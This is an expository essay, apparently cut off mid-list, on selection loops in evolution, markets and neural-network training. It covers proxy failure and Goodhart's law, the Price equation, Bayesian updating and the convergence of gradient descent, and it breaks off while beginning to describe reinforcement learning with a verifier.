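# Selection on a measured signal of quality: why it works and where it fails

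## The parts of a selection loop

A selection loop repeatedly scores variants and uses the scores to determine which of them persist, multiply or set the direction of the next step. Natural selection is the best-known example. Competition between firms works similarly, as does the training of neural networks, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Farmers have deliberately bred animals and crops this way for thousands of years. Biologists, economists and computer scientists mostly study these processes separately, although the processes share a good deal of mathematics. They also share a weakness, which is that the score is often only a stand-in for the quality people care about.

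Suppose a dairy farmer has two hundred cows that differ in how much milk they give, partly because of their genes. The farmer weighs each cow's milk, breeds the next generation from the cows that gave the most and sells the rest. The cows are the variants and the weight of milk is the measurement. The heritable part of a cow's yield carries over into the next round, but any extra milk she gave because she had the best corner of the pasture does not.

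Suppose five bakeries on a street differ in their recipes, prices and opening hours, and the measurement is profit. A bakery that loses money for long enough closes, while a profitable one stays open, may add a second shop, and soon has rivals copying its sourdough. Success carries over less reliably than in the herd, because rivals can copy only what they can see, which may not be what attracted the customers.

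Training a network to recognise animals in photographs uses a single network rather than a population. The network starts with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, set at random. A training program runs it on a batch of pictures that people have labelled "cat" or "horse" and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers depart from the labels. The program then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change of the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, and how steeply. It moves the parameters a little in that direction and carries the adjusted values over to the next batch. The variants in this loop are slightly different networks, which the program never has to build because the gradient gives the effect of every small change at once.

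### The argument for expecting improvement

The usual case for trusting such a loop has five premises:

1. The variants differ in quality.
2. The signal (the measured quantity, such as milk, profit or loss) tracks quality, so that better variants tend to score better.
3. The signal determines which variants stay in the process.
4. Whatever stays carries forward faithfully into the next round.
5. There are many rounds.

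Therefore quality rises.

A process can be a selection loop without meeting the second premise. If the signal tracks something worthless, the loop still runs and produces more of it.

The population geneticist George Price worked out a very general version of the idea around 1971, and it appeared two decades after his death as *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995). The paper starts with a row of flasks holding solutions of different strengths. Someone pours part of each flask into a beaker beside it. If more comes out of the strong flasks than the weak ones, the average strength is higher in the beakers than it was in the flasks. Selection in Price's sense is any process, with or without someone choosing, that produces a second set of things corresponding to the first, in amounts that depend non-randomly on some property of the originals.

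Price applies the same bookkeeping to chickens. Six parent birds carry twelve copies of a gene, seven of which are type G. The birds with more G conceive fewer chicks, so only nine of the eighteen copies that reach the next generation are G, and its share drops from 58% to 50%. Two of the chicks then die before hatching, which lowers the share by roughly another seven points. The next section derives Price's equation, which describes such changes in a general form.

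The five premises leave out some important points, including that selection uses up the differences it works on. A farmer who breeds only from the top few cows will eventually have a herd of near-equals, and improvement will stop unless something supplies new variation. Price adds that new variation does damage when selection is weak, because it then breaks down order faster than selection can restore it. So the first premise has to hold in every round, and selection has to continue just to preserve earlier gains.

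Faithful carrying forward is also hard to define, because it has to cover the level of quality as well as the ranking. Suppose a herd averages 20 kilograms of milk a day and the farmer breeds from cows that average 22. Every daughter takes exactly her mother's place in the ranking, but worsening pasture takes 2 kilograms off each new generation. The best cows still have the best daughters, but the herd still averages 20. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, warns that the standard verbal summaries of what natural selection requires all face counterexamples, and that their relation to the formal models is not straightforward. The five premises are a summary of that kind, useful for locating a failure, but nothing can be proved from them until someone specifies how closely the signal tracks quality and how much of the gain carries over.

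### Thermostats, sieves and lotteries

Price's definition may be too broad. It covers trial-and-error learning, the rise and fall of firms, and even crystals in a solution, where the impure ones dissolve and the pure ones grow. The philosopher of biology David Hull, in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, wanted an account of selection that covers evolution, the immune system's reactions and cultural learning, but not lead balls rolling down a slope or planets circling the sun. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, concede that this is far from easy.

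A thermostat resembles a selection loop but lacks two of its parts. It compares the temperature of a room with a setting and turns the heating on or off to close the gap, which engineers call error correction. It measures and repeats, but it compares no alternatives and accumulates nothing, so after ten winters it controls the room exactly as it did on the first day.

*Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, discusses a different dividing line, "retargetability". One commenter argued that a change in the environment sends natural selection in a new direction by the same mechanism, while it is hard to imagine changing what counts as downhill for water. Another replied that water on a suitably shaped surface will descend any function of two variables. Either way, the test does not separate selection from error correction, since anyone can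 retarget a thermostat by turning the dial.

Network training is a borderline case of selection. It resembles a thermostat in that the loss measures error and each step reduces it. But it counts as selection for two reasons. The gradient compares the possible small changes with one another, and the corrections accumulate in the parameters, so the finished network can classify animals in pictures that no one has labelled, whereas a thermostat can do nothing without its thermometer. A heating controller that tried several settings and kept the one that held the room steadiest would also be using selection. Someone who thinks that selection requires a population could reasonably call training "cumulative error correction" instead, and the mathematics would be the same.

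Sorting alone cannot keep raising quality. Price's example is a person who picks seven good apples out of twelve. This raises the average quality once, but never above that of the best apple already in the pile. Price counts this as selection. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006), which applies Price's definition to social and economic life, treats such "subset selection" as one of two forms. Subset selection is not a loop, though, because no new apples grow from the chosen ones. Similarly, a recession that closes the three worst bakeries on a street sorts them, but a loop also needs new bakers, or existing bakers with new recipes.

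A lottery draw doesn't depend on anything about the players, so copying a winner's habits helps nobody. Price remarks that a shopper who bought "Selected Eggs" would object on learning that someone had picked them at random. Random drift in a small population is more like selection. A gene can become common because its carriers happened to be on high ground during a flood. Their offspring inherit it and the change can build up over generations, so drift has every part of a selection loop except the link between the property and survival. Fitness therefore means the *expected* number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves, not the actual number.

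It may be impossible to tell luck from quality after only a few rounds. If 1,024 people enter a knockout coin-tossing tournament, the champion will have won ten tosses in a row by luck. More rounds help if each is a fresh test. A bakery that had a good year because of one enormous wedding order will probably do worse the next year, while one that had a good year because its bread was better probably won't.

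### Signal, goal and proxy

Price describes a prospector who chooses rock samples for their visible gold. In this mineral, gold occurs together with silver, which is hard to see, so the samples are also rich in silver. Gold is the signal. If the prospector's employer wants silver, silver is the goal (the quality that someone wants) and gold is a proxy (a signal that stands in for an unmeasured goal). The method works as long as the two metals occur together.

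*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why proxies are hard to avoid. Often no one can observe the goal directly. No one can foresee every consequence of rewarding a measure. And anyone who has to choose consistently between options needs to rank them, which in practice means reducing them to a single scale. The paper's opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where the colonial government wanted fewer rats but could not run a continuous rat census. It paid for dead rats, and later for their tails, and some residents began to breed rats.

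The same signal can be a goal for one person and a proxy for another. If the dairy farmer wants only milk, the scales measure the goal. If the farmer wants a healthy herd that will still be profitable in ten years, this year's milk is a proxy. Profit may be the bakery owner's goal, but Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, treats it as society's proxy for value to consumers. On that view, a bakery that earns more by selling worse bread has met its owner's goal while failing its customers. The network's signal is agreement with the labels, but the people who train it want correct answers on photographs they have not yet taken.

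Natural selection is difficult to describe in these terms because its signal, the offspring each animal in a wild herd leaves, does not stand in for some further quality that the process is meant to produce. A gene that spreads while making its carriers sickly does not defeat the aim of natural selection, because natural selection has no aim. One contributor to the LessWrong thread pointed out that biologists calculate fitness from the same births and deaths that it is supposed to explain. The reasoning is not circular, because biologists use the record of earlier generations to predict the present one, but it explains less than people tend to assume.

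To speak of proxy failure in nature, then, someone has to impute a goal. John and colleagues do this openly. A peahen behaves *as if* she were trying to have fit offspring and using the peacock's tail as her guide. Biologists call this way of talking teleonomic, meaning that it describes evolved behaviour by the end it appears to serve, without claiming that the bird has that end in mind. Imputing a goal is fairly safe here because biologists can estimate fitness separately from tails. If hens that choose the longest tails raise fewer surviving chicks, their preference has failed by a standard that comes from evolution. It is less safe when the imputed goal is the health of the animals or the survival of the species. Selection may well work against either, but calling that a failure applies the observer's standard. The farmer and the network's trainers, by contrast, have goals of their own,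 and we can ask them what they are.

### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

At least two people independently observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists the American psychologist Donald Campbell first and the British economist Charles Goodhart second. Campbell also did pioneering work on evolutionary epistemology, which treats the growth of knowledge as a process of blind variation and selection (Picciotto, 2019, *Donald T. Campbell’s Evolutionary Perspective and its Implications for Evaluation*).

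Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, contains what is now called Campbell's law. The more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, illustrate both effects. Under pressure to raise the rate, some departments failed to record complaints, which corrupted the number. Some burglars also got lighter sentences by confessing to a long list of unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed, which corrupted the justice system.

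Campbell admitted that the evidence for his law was mostly anecdotal. His most telling example comes from Chicago, where vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to do so. Votes had long determined who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. One city is weak evidence for a law, but the comparison isolates the relevant variable, which is how much depends on the number.

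Goodhart's version came from monetary policy. Britain adopted a new approach to managing money and credit in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, calls the experience that followed troublesome. Central banks in several countries were then choosing a measure of the money supply to target to control inflation, and each chose the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any pattern seen in the statistics is likely to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart (2006) kept that wording when applying the law to the European Central Bank.

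In a short retrospective, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. It was not a worked-out theory like the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when the policy that governs them changes. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened the old relationships anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

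Part of that pattern could have appeared even if nobody had reacted to the targets. A central bank that picks the measure with the closest past fit from several candidates is partly picking a lucky run, so the fit will then weaken. This luck can explain why the chosen measure's fit weakened most, but not why it became worse than that of the rejected measures. For that to happen, borrowers, banks or the authorities themselves must have changed their behaviour. Goodhart includes the authorities, who like to show that they have met their targets.

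Most people quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rather than Goodhart's own: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), a paper about the audit of British universities, in which Strathern was passing on a formulation by Keith Hoskin. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, notes that the remark concerned examination results. Strathern's wording is much easier to remember than the earlier versions, but it makes a stronger claim. Campbell had described a pressure that grows with use and Goodhart a tendency, whereas Strathern wrote that the measure stops being good.

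John and colleagues make a weaker claim, closer to Campbell's. They use "proxy failure" for a divergence between proxy and goal that is often only partial and that other pressures on the system may limit. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, object that the name "Goodhart's law" covers several different failures, and they distinguish at least four mechanisms. Not all of them require deliberate cheating.

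## The equation shared by evolution, Bayesian updating and gradient learning

George Price's equation splits any change in a population's average into two parts, selection and transmission. Selection changes the average because some members contribute more than others to the next round, and transmission changes it because descendants differ from the members they came from. Cows, bakeries and hypotheses all fit this description, and the parameters of a neural network fit it with some adjustment. This is why evolution, statistical inference and machine learning can look like versions of one process. The algebra is short and sound, but people disagree about how much it establishes.

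### From definitions to the Price equation

In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) derives the equation from definitions alone. Parents of type i make up a share qᵢ of the population and have the value zᵢ for some trait. Their descendants make up a share qᵢ′ of the next population and have an average trait value of zᵢ′.

1. Relative fitness is the growth of a type's share, wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ. Because the new shares add up to one, the average of w over the old population is exactly 1.
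2. The new average trait is the sum of all the qᵢ′zᵢ′. Replacing qᵢ′ with qᵢwᵢ, and zᵢ′ with zᵢ + Δzᵢ, turns this into E(wz) + E(wΔz), where E means the average over the old population.
3. The old average trait is E(z). Subtracting it leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz).
4. Since E(w) = 1, the quantity E(wz) − E(z) equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of the covariance of w and z.

The result is the Price equation:

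change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance measures selection, and is positive when members with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. The other term measures transmission, and weights each parent's copying error by the parent's fitness.

Suppose a field holds equal numbers of sunflowers 1, 2 and 3 metres tall, with relative fitness 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The average height is 2 metres. After one round, the descendants of the three types make up a sixth, a third and a half of the field. If they grew exactly as tall as their parents, the average would be 2.33 metres, so selection adds 0.33 metres. But suppose the soil is getting poorer, and every plant ends up 0.2 metres shorter than its parent. The transmission term is then −0.2, and the average rises by only 0.13 metres. If every plant were 0.4 metres shorter than its parent, the average would fall, even though the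 tallest plants left the most seed.

Price also wrote the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope is that of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. Here fitness rises by 0.5 per metre and the variance of height (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.67, so the product is again 0.33. Gardner points out that this works even if the true relationship is not a straight line. If the middle plants did best, with fitness 0.5, 2 and 0.5, the best-fitting line would be flat, and the equation would correctly show the average height staying at 2 metres. Selection would still make the field more uniform. The equation shows this when it is applied to each plant's squared distance from 2 metres, the average of which falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

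### Fisher's theorem and the breeder's equation

If the trait is fitness itself, the selection term becomes Cov(w, w), the variance of fitness. Selection then raises average relative fitness by an amount equal to the variance of relative fitness. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (Lagatta, 2022) gives Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection in this form. Among the sunflowers the variance is 0.17, so average fitness rises from 1 to 1.17 if each type keeps its old fitness while the shares change.

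Fisher's own version uses the additive genetic variance, the part that comes from summing the separate effects of genes, instead of the whole variance. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so offspring tend not to inherit an advantage that depends on a particular combination.

Because a variance can't be negative, *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* concludes from the theorem that natural selection can only improve fitness. Mutation and changes in how genes affect fitness may raise or lower it, so the theorem doesn't prove that evolution always raises fitness. According to *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, the theorem gives the change that would occur if the genes' average effects on fitness stayed constant. Price, whom Lagatta quotes, blamed the long confusion over the theorem on readers who took Fisher to mean the total change "rather than just the fraction of this due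 to natural selection".

Frank (2017) notes in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* that average relative fitness is 1 by definition, both before and after selection, so the transmission term must exactly cancel the gain from selection. For example, a 3-metre sunflower that once stood well above the average has less of an advantage now that its neighbours are taller. The average number of seeds per plant may still rise, fall or stay the same.

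*A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* treats the theorem as essentially a proposal for how to define fitness and "due to natural selection". In a model where fitness changes over time, the paper finds that equating the additive variance with the effect of selection is "not quite right".

The breeder's equation goes back to the trait that the breeder wants to change. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it by splitting the trait into a part g that parents pass on and a part ε that they don't, such as the benefit of a good corner of the pasture. If offspring inherit g and nothing else shifts their average, then Δz = −ε for each parent. The transmission term cancels whatever selection achieved by favouring lucky parents, and leaves Cov(w, g). The familiar form is

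R = S × h²

S, the selection differential, is the parents' average, weighted by their contribution to breeding, minus the population's average. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the trait's variance that comes from g. The response, R, is how far the offspring's average moves. For sunflowers in constant soil, S is 0.33 metres, and a heritability of 0.6 would make the next generation 0.2 metres taller.

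Replacing Cov(w, g) with S × h² requires that the inherited part affect fitness only through the trait. *The 'algebra of evolution'*, which concerns body mass in a wild bird population, calls the assumptions demanding. The trait must cause the differences in fitness, and the calculation must include any genetically correlated traits that also cause them. A farmer who picks cows by their milk can come close to meeting these assumptions, because the farmer's choice causes the differences in fitness. The assumptions are much less likely to hold in the wild.

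Much of the effect of selection can be lost between generations, as it is in red deer. According to *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, hinds that calved early had more offspring over their lives, which gives a selection differential of 1.37 days towards earlier calving. The heritability was only 0.17, so the predicted response is about a quarter of a day per generation. Culling reduced the response further. The equation predicts a shift of about two days over the 45 years of the study from the females that died naturally, but essentially none from those that were culled. Stalkers evidently did not spare the early calvers, so fitness and calving date hardly covaried among the deer they shot.

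Sometimes a trait doesn't respond to selection at all. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* reports that a line bred for small size failed to shrink, despite steady and substantial selection. Simulations ruled out random drift, and the researchers reviewed thirteen possible explanations from the literature for why predicted responses to selection fail to appear.

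### Hypotheses as competing types

If every type breeds true, the transmission term is zero and only the shares change. Writing W for the number of descendants that each member leaves, the rule is

new share = old share × W / average W

This is the step-by-step form of the replicator equation. In continuous time it becomes dqᵢ/dt = qᵢ(Wᵢ − W̄), where W̄ is the average fitness, so a type's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. The equation describes selection in a large population without mutation or sex.

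Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, and its likelihood is the probability that it gave to what then happened. The rule is

new probability = old probability × likelihood / average likelihood

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, shows that Bayesian updating and evolutionary selection follow the same equation. Hypotheses correspond to types, their probabilities to the types' shares of the population, and their likelihoods to fitness. Wealth in a market can follow the same equation, as the section on prices and profits explains.

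Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, and each hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. The coin lands heads. The likelihoods of heads are 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.65. The fair coin's probability becomes 0.5 × 0.5/0.65, or about 38%, and the weighted coin's rises to 62%. Two equally common strains of bacteria that leave 5 and 8 descendants per cell would have the same shares in the next generation. A second head raises the weighted coin's probability to 72%, and a tail after that lowers it to 51%.

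In this example, a hypothesis has a different fitness after a tail than after a head, so Shalizi compares Bayesian updating to natural selection in a fluctuating environment with no source of new variation. A hypothesis that starts with probability zero therefore stays at zero whatever the evidence, just as selection cannot spread a gene that no organism carries.

Sharing an equation does not guarantee that either process reaches a good result. Shalizi proves convergence only with several further assumptions. One is that each hypothesis's average log-likelihood per observation, relative to that of the true process, approaches a fixed value as data accumulate. Another, roughly, is that the prior doesn't put too much weight on bad hypotheses that take a long time to rule out. Probability then concentrates on the available hypotheses closest to the truth, even if every available hypothesis is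 false.

Shalizi's example is a source of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length. Every hypothesis in the set treats every short sequence as possible. As the data accumulate, the hypotheses' combined forecast of the next symbol approaches the best possible forecast, but they still imply that a single 1 can occur between two 0s, which never happens. Bayesian updating here selects for success at prediction, and it achieves that without producing a correct account of the source.

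### From populations to gradients

Ordinary network training has only one set of parameters at a time, so bringing it under the Price equation takes an extra step. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites the equation as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

θ stands for the parameters, or in biology the average traits. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M converts these slopes into changes in the parameters, and can amplify change in some directions and reduce it in others. The bias b covers systematic changes that the force doesn't produce directly, and ξ is random noise with a mean of zero. In the sunflower field, f is 0.5, M is the variance of 0.67, and b is the loss of 0.2 metres. With several traits, f becomes a list of slopes and M a table of variances and covariances.

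A population's slope becomes a gradient as the population narrows. Suppose performance is the cube of a single parameter, and three equally common variants have the values 1, 2 and 3. Their performances are 1, 8 and 27, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 13. If the variants are 1.9, 2 and 2.1 instead, the slope is 12.01. In the limit it reaches 12, which is the gradient of the curve at 2. (Relative fitness would divide all of these slopes by average performance, which changes only the scale.)

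The variance, however, is a hundred times smaller in the narrow population than in the wide one, and at a single point it is zero. A population with no variation cannot move by selection, however steep the slope. So in gradient training the programmer has to choose the metric, M, which in a herd of cows is a property of the population. Frank argues, correctly, that the law has the same form either way, because the update depends only on the values of the terms and not on how they were obtained.

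The simplest way to decide how far to move is to multiply the gradient by a fixed step size. Newton's method instead divides the gradient by the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose performance is 10 − (θ − 5)², which peaks at θ = 5, and the search starts at θ = 2. The slope there is 6 and the curvature is 2, so Newton's method moves θ by 3 and reaches the peak. A fixed step size of 0.1 would move θ by only 0.6, while a step size of 1 would move it to 8, as far from the peak as it started.

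Evolution is analogous to Newton's method, which takes short steps in directions where the surface bends sharply. A population likewise takes short steps in directions where its members hardly vary. Frank treats low variance as a kind of high curvature, since a narrow distribution has a sharply curved peak.

Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data. The estimate equals the true gradient plus sampling error, which supplies the noise term and shrinks as batches get larger. Adam, a widely used refinement, keeps two running averages for each parameter. The average of recent gradients keeps the parameter moving in its recent direction. Engineers call this momentum, and Frank counts it as bias. The average of recent squared gradients enters the metric. Adam divides each step by the square root of this average,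 so parameters with steep or erratic gradients move less.

| Process | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness on each trait | Variances and covariances of the traits | Systematic differences between parents and offspring | Chance in survival and reproduction |
| Newton's method | Gradient | Inverse of the curvature | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient | Fixed step size | None | Luck of the batch |
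| Adam | Gradient | Step size divided by the typical size of recent gradients | Momentum | Luck of the batch |

Some algorithms lie between the two extremes. One that Frank discusses, CMA-ES, handles problems where nobody can calculate a gradient. It samples parameter settings around its current best guess, tests them, and moves the guess towards those that scored highest. It also adjusts the spread of the next sample to keep enough variation in promising directions for the search to continue. Natural selection doesn't maintain variation in this way, and mutation may take a long time to restore what strong selection uses up.

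### Is it only bookkeeping?

Frank calls the force-metric-bias law "simply a notational partition of change", and in the 1990s he described the Price equation as a mathematical tautology. Others have since made the same point as a criticism. Frank's 2012 paper reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner answers that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. On this view, the equation defines selection, and forecasting requires other models.

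I think both sides are right about the equation, and the disagreement is over what people do with it.

 

The equation has limits when applied to data. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies it to the unpredictability of songs as they pass from one set of people to the next. Calculating the covariance requires figures for both sets, and those figures already show the change. The equation therefore provides no new estimate, and the next cultural generation may have a different covariance.

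For the sunflowers, too, knowing the new average height after one round is not enough to predict the next, which depends on the whole spread of heights and on the fitness each height then brings. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* describes assumptions that make a forecast possible, though the forecast then depends on them. If there are only two types, the average determines the share of each. If a trait varies continuously, one can assume that it follows a bell curve.

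Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, a working paper on replicator equations with mutation, separates identities from results about where a system ends up. The types' shares of the population always add up to one, but this is an identity and doesn't imply convergence. In continuous time, the population settles into a single mix if fitnesses and mutation rates stay fixed, every type has positive fitness, and every type can eventually give rise to every other. The fittest type may not be the most common in that mix. If 99% of all offspring are type B and 1% are type A, whatever their parents were, type A will settle at 1% of the population even if it is ten times as fit.

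How much of a change counts as selection depends partly on convention. Suppose only the tallest sunflowers have offspring shorter than themselves, by 0.6 metres, and the average height rises by 0.03 metres. Price's split attributes 0.33 metres to selection and −0.30 to transmission. An equally valid split in Frank's 2012 paper pairs fitness with the offspring's height instead of the parent's, and attributes 0.23 metres to selection and −0.20 to transmission.

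A slope measured in one population may also be wrong for the next. In the cube example, the slope was 13 for the wide population and 12.01 for the narrow one, although the link between parameter and performance was the same. *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, on when helping relatives evolves, argues that a rule that is always correct should also separate the model's parameters from the population's current state.

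Another weakness of Frank's law as a theory of learning is that no update could violate it. A program that ignored its data and shrank every parameter towards zero would still fit the law, with all of the change in its parameters counted in the bias term. The law is useful for comparing algorithms and may suggest ideas that carry over between fields, but fitting it is no evidence that a process learns.

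The identity implies that, in any selection loop, selection raises the average of a trait only if the trait varies and covaries with fitness, and that the gain lasts only if transmission doesn't cancel it. Frank describes a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan that shows how much depends on the covariance. Each organism inherits a string of 20 binary digits, and only one string out of about a million brings any advantage. A string with 19 correct digits does no better than one with 5, so closeness to the target has practically no covariance with fitness, and selection does almost nothing to increase it. If each organism can try random changes to its string during its lifetime, without passing them on, those that start closer are more likely to hit the target. Closeness then covaries with fitness, and selection can move the inherited strings towards the target.

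The same algebra applies when fitness depends on a measured trait y and not directly on the trait z that someone wants. Selection then changes the average of z by the slope of fitness on y multiplied by the covariance of y and z. For example, Price's prospector picks rocks for their gold while the employer wants silver. If each extra gram of gold raises a rock's relative fitness by 0.5, and the covariance of gold and silver is 0.4, the average silver content rises by 0.2 grams. If the covariance were −0.4, the same selection would lower it by 0.2 grams.

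## When gradient training converges, and how wrong its signal may be

The signal in gradient training can be imperfect and still useful, as long as it points in roughly the right direction. But training can fail even with a perfect signal if the steps are too long.

### Step size and curvature

Gradient descent can diverge even when the slope is exactly right at every step, if the steps are too large. Suppose the loss is f(x) = x², where x is the only parameter, and the step size η is fixed. The slope at x is 2x, so one step downhill takes x to x − 2ηx, multiplying it by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.4 the multiplier is 0.2, and x goes from 1 to 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, quickly approaching the minimum at 0. With η = 1.1 the multiplier is −1.2, and x goes from 1 to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, overshooting the minimum by more each time.

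The largest step size at which gradient descent converges depends on the curvature of the loss. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) starts from the loss ½Sx², which has curvature S everywhere. A step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so gradient descent converges if η is below 2/S and diverges if it is above. For x², the curvature is 2 and the limit is 1. With many parameters, the most sharply curved direction sets the limit, and the flattest ones determine how long training takes. On the loss x² + 0.01y², a step size of 0.4 removes 80% of x at each step but only 0.8% of y, so y is still at 45% of its starting value after 100 steps.

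Training can still work when a network's sharpness, its largest curvature in any direction, reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, although one might expect it to fail there. In one run by Cohen and colleagues, an image-recognition network was trained with η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness climbed to 200 by about step 2,900. The parameters then swung back and forth more and more widely, and the loss rose. But the sharpness soon dropped below 200 without any intervention, and the swings died down. The sharpness hovered around the limit for the rest of the run, while the loss fell over the long term. This happens because swinging along the sharpest direction pushes the parameters towards flatter regions, an effect that an approximation based on curvature alone leaves out. According to *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), a large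 part of training happens at this limit, and the theory of it is still incomplete.

### Noisy gradients

If the step size is fixed, sampling errors from small batches keep the parameters moving around the minimum instead of letting them settle there. On the loss ½x², with slope errors that have a standard deviation of 1, a step size of 0.1 leaves x typically 0.23 away from the minimum, and a step size of 0.01 leaves it 0.07 away. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) shows more generally that, for bowl-shaped losses, halving the step size halves the upper limit on the remaining excess loss but takes about twice as many steps.

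The Robbins–Monro conditions, named after two statisticians, specify how to shrink the steps so that the remaining error vanishes:

- The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the parameters can reach a minimum however far away it is.
- The squares of the step sizes must add up to a finite number, so that the accumulated noise stays limited.

Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on add up to only about 1.64, so training may stop short. A fixed step size fails the second condition. The 1, 1/2, 1/3 schedule is also a way to calculate a mean. Someone who estimates the average height of a crowd, and corrects the estimate after the kth person by 1/k of the gap between that person's height and the estimate, gets the mean of the heights so far.

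Training can converge even if the gradient estimate is wrong on average. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* requires only that the estimate's expected value point downhill to a sufficient degree, and that its size and spread stay within bounds. If an instrument reports the slope at its true size but gets the sign wrong 40% of the time, its average report is 60% − 40% = 20% of the true slope, so descent still works, about five times as slowly. If it gets the sign wrong 60% of the time, the average report points uphill, and averaging more reports only makes the movement in the wrong direction steadier.

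A constant error instead shifts the point where training settles. If the instrument always adds 0.2 to the slope of x², training settles where 2x + 0.2 = 0, at x = −0.1 rather than at the true minimum, x = 0. The error hardly matters far from the minimum, but close to it the true slope is smaller than the error.

### Saddles and poor minima

If the loss is not bowl-shaped, the Robbins–Monro conditions guarantee much less. They ensure that the expected size of the gradient keeps returning close to zero, so training keeps coming close to stationary points, where the slope is zero in every direction. A stationary point may be the best possible set of parameters, but it may also be the bottom of a shallower valley or a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, as x² − y² does at the origin.

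Saddles mainly delay training. On x² − y², a run that starts at exactly y = 0 moves to the origin and stays there, but each step multiplies any error in y by 1 + 2η, so noise soon carries the run away. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, with probability 1, noisy gradient descent converges to a set of stationary points with equal loss and avoids saddles that curve downwards in at least one direction. The proof assumes a smooth loss, errors that average zero and suitably shrinking steps.

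Poor local minima are harder to rule out. A stationary point is a minimum only if the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a stationary point with 20 directions would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being a minimum. Networks have millions of directions or more. The directions aren't independent, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews more careful arguments, based on an analogy with disordered magnets, that poor minima become exponentially rare in high dimensions. It also describes a proof that in large enough networks of a common type, all the best solutions lie in one connected region.

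Smaller networks do get stuck. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, simulated a "student" network learning to imitate a "teacher" from 10,000 random starts. When both had 17 units, the student could have matched the teacher exactly, but training often stopped at one of a few levels of loss. In these traps, some of the student's units pointed the wrong way and the others had adjusted to compensate, so no small change reduced the loss. When the student had 19 units, the traps largely disappeared.

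*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that common training methods can fail to reach the best parameters in deep networks. One of its arguments concerns units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If all the parameters of a later layer start out negative, the layer outputs only zeros and blocks the gradient. With two units per layer and six parameters, each layer has a 1 in 64 chance of this, so a network with 100 such layers has a 79% chance of containing at least one that blocks the gradient. With a hundred units per layer, the chance is negligible. The evidence therefore suggests that training large networks usually reaches a low loss, though not necessarily the lowest. How useful a low loss is depends on what the loss measures.

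### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

A photograph of a horse comes with a label to compare the network's answer with. Many tasks have no single correct output, but someone can write a program that checks the result, for example by running a piece of code on test cases. Reinforcement learning with a verifier uses such checks to train a language model, a network that writes text by choosing one word or word fragment after another. A widely used method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which repeats four steps:

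1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. The verifier marks each answer 1 (pass) or 0 (fail).
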